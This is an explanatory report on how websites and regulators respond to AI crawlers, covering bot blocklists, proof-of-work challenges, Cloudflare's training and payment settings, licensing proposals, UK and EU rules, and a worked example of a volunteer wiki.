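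Blocklists refuse visitors by user agent or address. They work well only against companies that name their crawlers honestly, and they also block people the site's operator never meant to refuse. Blocking a cloud provider's addresses shuts out readers whose employers send their traffic through that provider. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler probably hurts university researchers more than OpenAI, which has its own crawler. Site operators should also make their robots.txt file match what they block. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare found that some crawlers' owners use a mismatch as an excuse to ignore the file or get round the block.

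Anubis, the tool that GNOME installed, sends each new browser a random string of text. The browser appends a number to the string and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a code that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The code must start with a set number of zeros, so the browser has to guess numbers until one works. Each digit of the code has 16 possible values, so finding a code that starts with four zeros takes 16⁴ = 65,536 guesses on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation, and it then gives the browser a pass, normally for a week.

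The puzzle costs a determined crawler very little. On a computer that makes a million guesses a second, a reader waits 0.07 seconds once a week. At the same speed, a crawler that throws away its pass and solves a new puzzle for each of a million pages needs about 18 hours of processor time, which costs less than a dollar at five cents an hour. Requiring six zeros would raise that cost to about $230, but an old phone that makes 100,000 guesses a second would then take nearly three minutes to open the site. Anubis probably works because many crawlers can't run a browser's code, so it may stop working once their operators add that ability.

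The puzzle also blocks people who turn off JavaScript, the language browsers run on web pages. It blocks archives too, unless the operator exempts them.

### One crawler for search and training

A site can refuse GPTBot without hurting its place in Google's results, but refusing Googlebot, which serves both search and AI, would remove the site from them. Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot also serve both purposes. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, call this a "Faustian bargain" for small sites, which must allow training or risk not being found. When they wrote that in July 2026, Cloudflare was planning to judge such crawlers by all their purposes from 15 September, so a customer who had refused training would then also block Googlebot.

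Cloudflare dropped that plan. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes its replacement. A setting called Disallow AI Training blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets in Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, but adds a line to robots.txt asking Google, Microsoft and Apple not to train on what they fetch. The stricter setting, Block, shuts out all of these crawlers, so an owner who chooses it because it sounds stronger can now disappear from Google. Few owners want that. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training, but under 1% refuse search.

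Montti (2026), in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, covered an anecdotal claim that sites had already dropped out of Google that way in August. Cloudflare says that Block did not apply to Googlebot at the time, so there may have been another cause.

Cloudflare can block GPTBot, but under the new setting it lets Googlebot take the page and relies on Google not to train on it. Google and Apple honour such refusals, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft does not yet read the setting but aims to start in early 2027. If a company trained on a page despite a refusal, the site's operator couldn't tell from the log.

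The defaults also favour commercial sites. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a guide for online shops, explains that new sites with adverts start with training disallowed and agents blocked on the pages that carry adverts, while new sites without adverts start with everything allowed. A volunteer project that refuses advertising therefore gets no protection until somebody changes the settings.

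### Charging for crawls or for answers

Cloudflare has been testing a system called Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server can reply with a price, and Cloudflare collects the money. The sums are likely to be small. Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal includes a sample price of $0.002 for each training request. At that price, the imaginary cookery site that received 120,000 training requests a year would earn $240, if every crawler paid and none made fewer requests.

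In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning its charge for collecting pages into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). Chowdhury reports that the company considers the number of fetches a poor measure of value and is trying the new system with two small AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Charging for use suits publishers better because a popular article earns more than one nobody asks about. But a site can't count how often its work appears in a chatbot's answers, so it has to rely on the AI company's figures.

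### Terms that a program can read

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on a common vocabulary for AI preferences. In July 2026 the group's page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, still gave August as the target for a proposed standard. Another draft appeared that month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which states that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The group has also removed its disputed terms on search and AI output, according to an IETF meeting summary. Sites may eventually have a standard way to refuse training, but the draft lacks the terms a publisher would need to refuse AI answers that replace its pages, and the standard will not enforce any preferences.

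Really Simple Licensing (RSL) goes further by letting a site attach licence terms and prices to its content. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 and counted more than 1,500 supporting organisations. The RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament explains that a site could stay in ordinary search results while reserving or licensing training and AI summaries. But nearly all the new supporters the committee named are publishers. The terms are of little use until AI companies accept them, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore RSL too.

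Chowdhury's terms.txt, proposed in September 2026, tries to add enforcement without a company like Cloudflare in the middle. It works as follows:

1. The site publishes a file that gives terms for each part of the site and each purpose. In Chowdhury's example, search engines and archives can fetch articles free, and training crawlers pay.
2. A crawler signs its request with a cryptographic key that its operator has published, and states its purpose in the signed part.
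3. The site's server checks the signature and sends the page, a price or a refusal.
4. If it sends the page, it adds a signed receipt, so both sides have a record of the terms.

The signature would stop impostors from using GPTBot's name, and the separate purposes would let a site admit archives and researchers while refusing companies. In Chowdhury's tests on a single processor, the checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. That is negligible for a server like the club's, which takes 200 milliseconds to build a catalogue page.

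But a site can't force anyone to sign, and demanding signatures everywhere would shut out ordinary readers. Chowdhury concedes that a signature proves who stated a purpose but not that the statement is true, so a company could fetch a page for search and train on it later. Terms.txt is still one researcher's prototype. Chowdhury offers a test of failure that would suit any of these schemes. If sites publish terms for a year and AI companies don't change their behaviour, the incentive to behave better doesn't come from the sites.

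Signatures might also disadvantage small, legitimate visitors. Lee and Becker admit that a system built on trusted identities may not cover people who can't make themselves identifiable. A student with a homemade crawler could be one of them.

### Answers that replace the source

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has gone furthest in giving sites a say over whether AI answers use their content. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to let sites withhold their search content from its AI features and from training. Google may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary results for doing so. It must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their content in AI features. Most of these rules came into force on 3 December, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites refuse page by page.

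Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA judged that this would be about as effective as better controls but less proportionate, and noted that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. That is true, but separate crawlers would at least let site owners see in their logs what each visit was for. The CMA will instead rely on reports from Google, which must explain, among other things, how it avoids getting the same content elsewhere when a publisher has refused.

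Google made its opt-out control available worldwide on 31 August. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, found publishers reluctant to use it. A site must opt out of all of Google's AI search features or none, and in November publishers still had no figures on how many clicks those features send them. Google had until 3 December to give such figures to British publishers and had not promised them to publishers elsewhere. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, suspects that Google wants to send just enough readers to keep publishers from opting out.

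Even with perfect figures, each site would face an awkward choice. If the club opts out and Google writes the summary from another gardening site, the club loses its chance of being cited. The club gains only if the summary disappears. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, so removing them would raise those clicks by about two-thirds (1/0.602 = 1.66). But for a common question like when to prune an apple tree, the summary would disappear only if nearly every site with a good answer opted out. The European Commission has also been asking publishers whether they plan to use the control, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

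Courts could limit substitution more directly. The EU's Court of Justice would do so if it followed Szpunar's advice on answers that stay too close to an article's expression. That would help a columnist more than a gardening club, because the club's guide is mostly facts.

### What an organisation's own rules can do

Rules on AI use can address the companies' conduct, the quality of the work or the load on websites, and it helps to know which of these a rule is meant to address. Debian's rule leaves out scraping. Gentoo, another volunteer project that produces a free operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics, but left open reconsidering the ban if someone proposed a tool that avoided those concerns. An organisation that objects only to how companies collected their data should include a similar exception, since a ban on all models would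 also exclude Apertus and Comma.

A rule meant to reduce the load on websites should cover retrieval and agents. If 500 employees each ask a chatbot ten questions a day and it opens three pages per question, that makes 15,000 requests a day, spread over so many sites that hardly any operator would notice. One employee who sets an agent to copy a whole museum catalogue could do far more damage. So requiring agents to obey robots.txt, work slowly and use bulk downloads where they exist would probably help websites more than limiting the number of questions employees can ask. The rule has failed if a site complains or if staff carry on with personal accounts.

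### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act links the two problems by making a rule about data collection a condition of selling a model. Article 53 requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and honouring the copyright refusals that sites can make under the 2019 directive. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems left these duties in place.

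The Act's preamble adds that the duty applies wherever the training took place. Otherwise, a company could train in a country with looser rules and sell the model in Europe, much as the *Getty* ruling allows in Britain. But a preamble can only guide how courts read a law, and a country's copyright law normally covers only copying done there. A company that trained in California could therefore argue in court that the duty doesn't apply to it.

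The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, won't get round paywalls and will skip known piracy sites. They also promise to reduce the risk of infringing answers and to accept complaints from rights holders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but the Act binds all of these companies. The robots.txt promise covers crawling for training, so it probably doesn't cover fetchers such as ChatGPT-User.

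Companies must also publish a summary of their training data, which outsiders can check. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out tests for these summaries, such as whether a company lists every crawler it used and describes how those crawlers treated robots.txt, captchas and paywalls. A site operator who finds one of the company's crawlers in a server log but not in the summary has grounds for a complaint. Text bought from a broker would be much harder to trace.

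None of this limits how fast a crawler works, nor does it bring back lost readers.

### Asking before buying

A university that buys a chatbot for 30,000 students has more influence than any of them, and it can ask for commitments before it signs. Useful questions include:

- Which crawlers does the company run, and does it publish their names and addresses?
- Did it remove pages whose owners have since refused, including from copies it took years ago?
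- Does it buy scraped text, and does it require the seller to obey refusals?
- Does its user-triggered fetcher obey robots.txt?

Anthropic and OpenAI already give different answers to the last question. The university can check this answer by asking the chatbot to open a page on a test site that refuses it. The other answers are harder to verify, so the contract should let the university leave if they turn out to be false.

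Few buyers are required to ask these questions. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage their data and document where it came from, but for most such systems this requirement applies only from December 2027. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI are voluntary. A buyer's questions also don't help a site that is losing readers, unless the university adds a condition about use, such as prominent links to sources.

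### A volunteer-run wiki

A hypothetical wiki about old sewing machines has 20,000 articles under an open licence, one rented server and no adverts. Over the past year its monthly readership has fallen from 55,000 to 46,000. It also goes offline for about three hours a week.

The volunteers start by checking the server log. On a bad day the server receives a million requests, 900,000 of them for old versions of articles or comparisons between versions. The requests come from 300,000 addresses, so a limit on each address would do nothing. The volunteers decide to require an account for opening old versions and comparisons. The server now answers about 100,000 requests a day, a little over one a second, and the outages stop. Search engines can still read every article. The volunteers also publish a monthly copy of the whole wiki, so archives and researchers lose nothing, but readers now have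 to sign in to check who wrote a claim.

The outages lasted three hours a week, or 1.8% of the time, so they turned away only about 1,000 of the 9,000 missing readers. The figure could be 2,000 if they came at busy hours. The rest left for other reasons, so ending the outages wouldn't bring them back. Estimates of Wikipedia's loss to AI Overviews range from about 5% to 16.5% of visits, which here would mean losing between 2,750 and 9,100 readers. If the wiki has one editor for every 5,500 readers, as Wikipedia roughly does, losing 9,000 readers will eventually mean losing one or two of its ten editors. Payment for retrieval could cover the server bill, but it wouldn't replace those editors.

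Google's opt-out is more likely to work here than for the gardening club, because few other sites explain how to thread a 1930s machine. But the open licence lets anyone republish the articles, so Google could answer from a copy. It isn't clear whether the CMA would count that as getting round the opt-out.

Once Google offers page-level controls, due by March 2027, the volunteers can test whether opting out helps. They could withdraw a random half of the articles from Google's AI features and compare visits from search for the two halves over the following three months.
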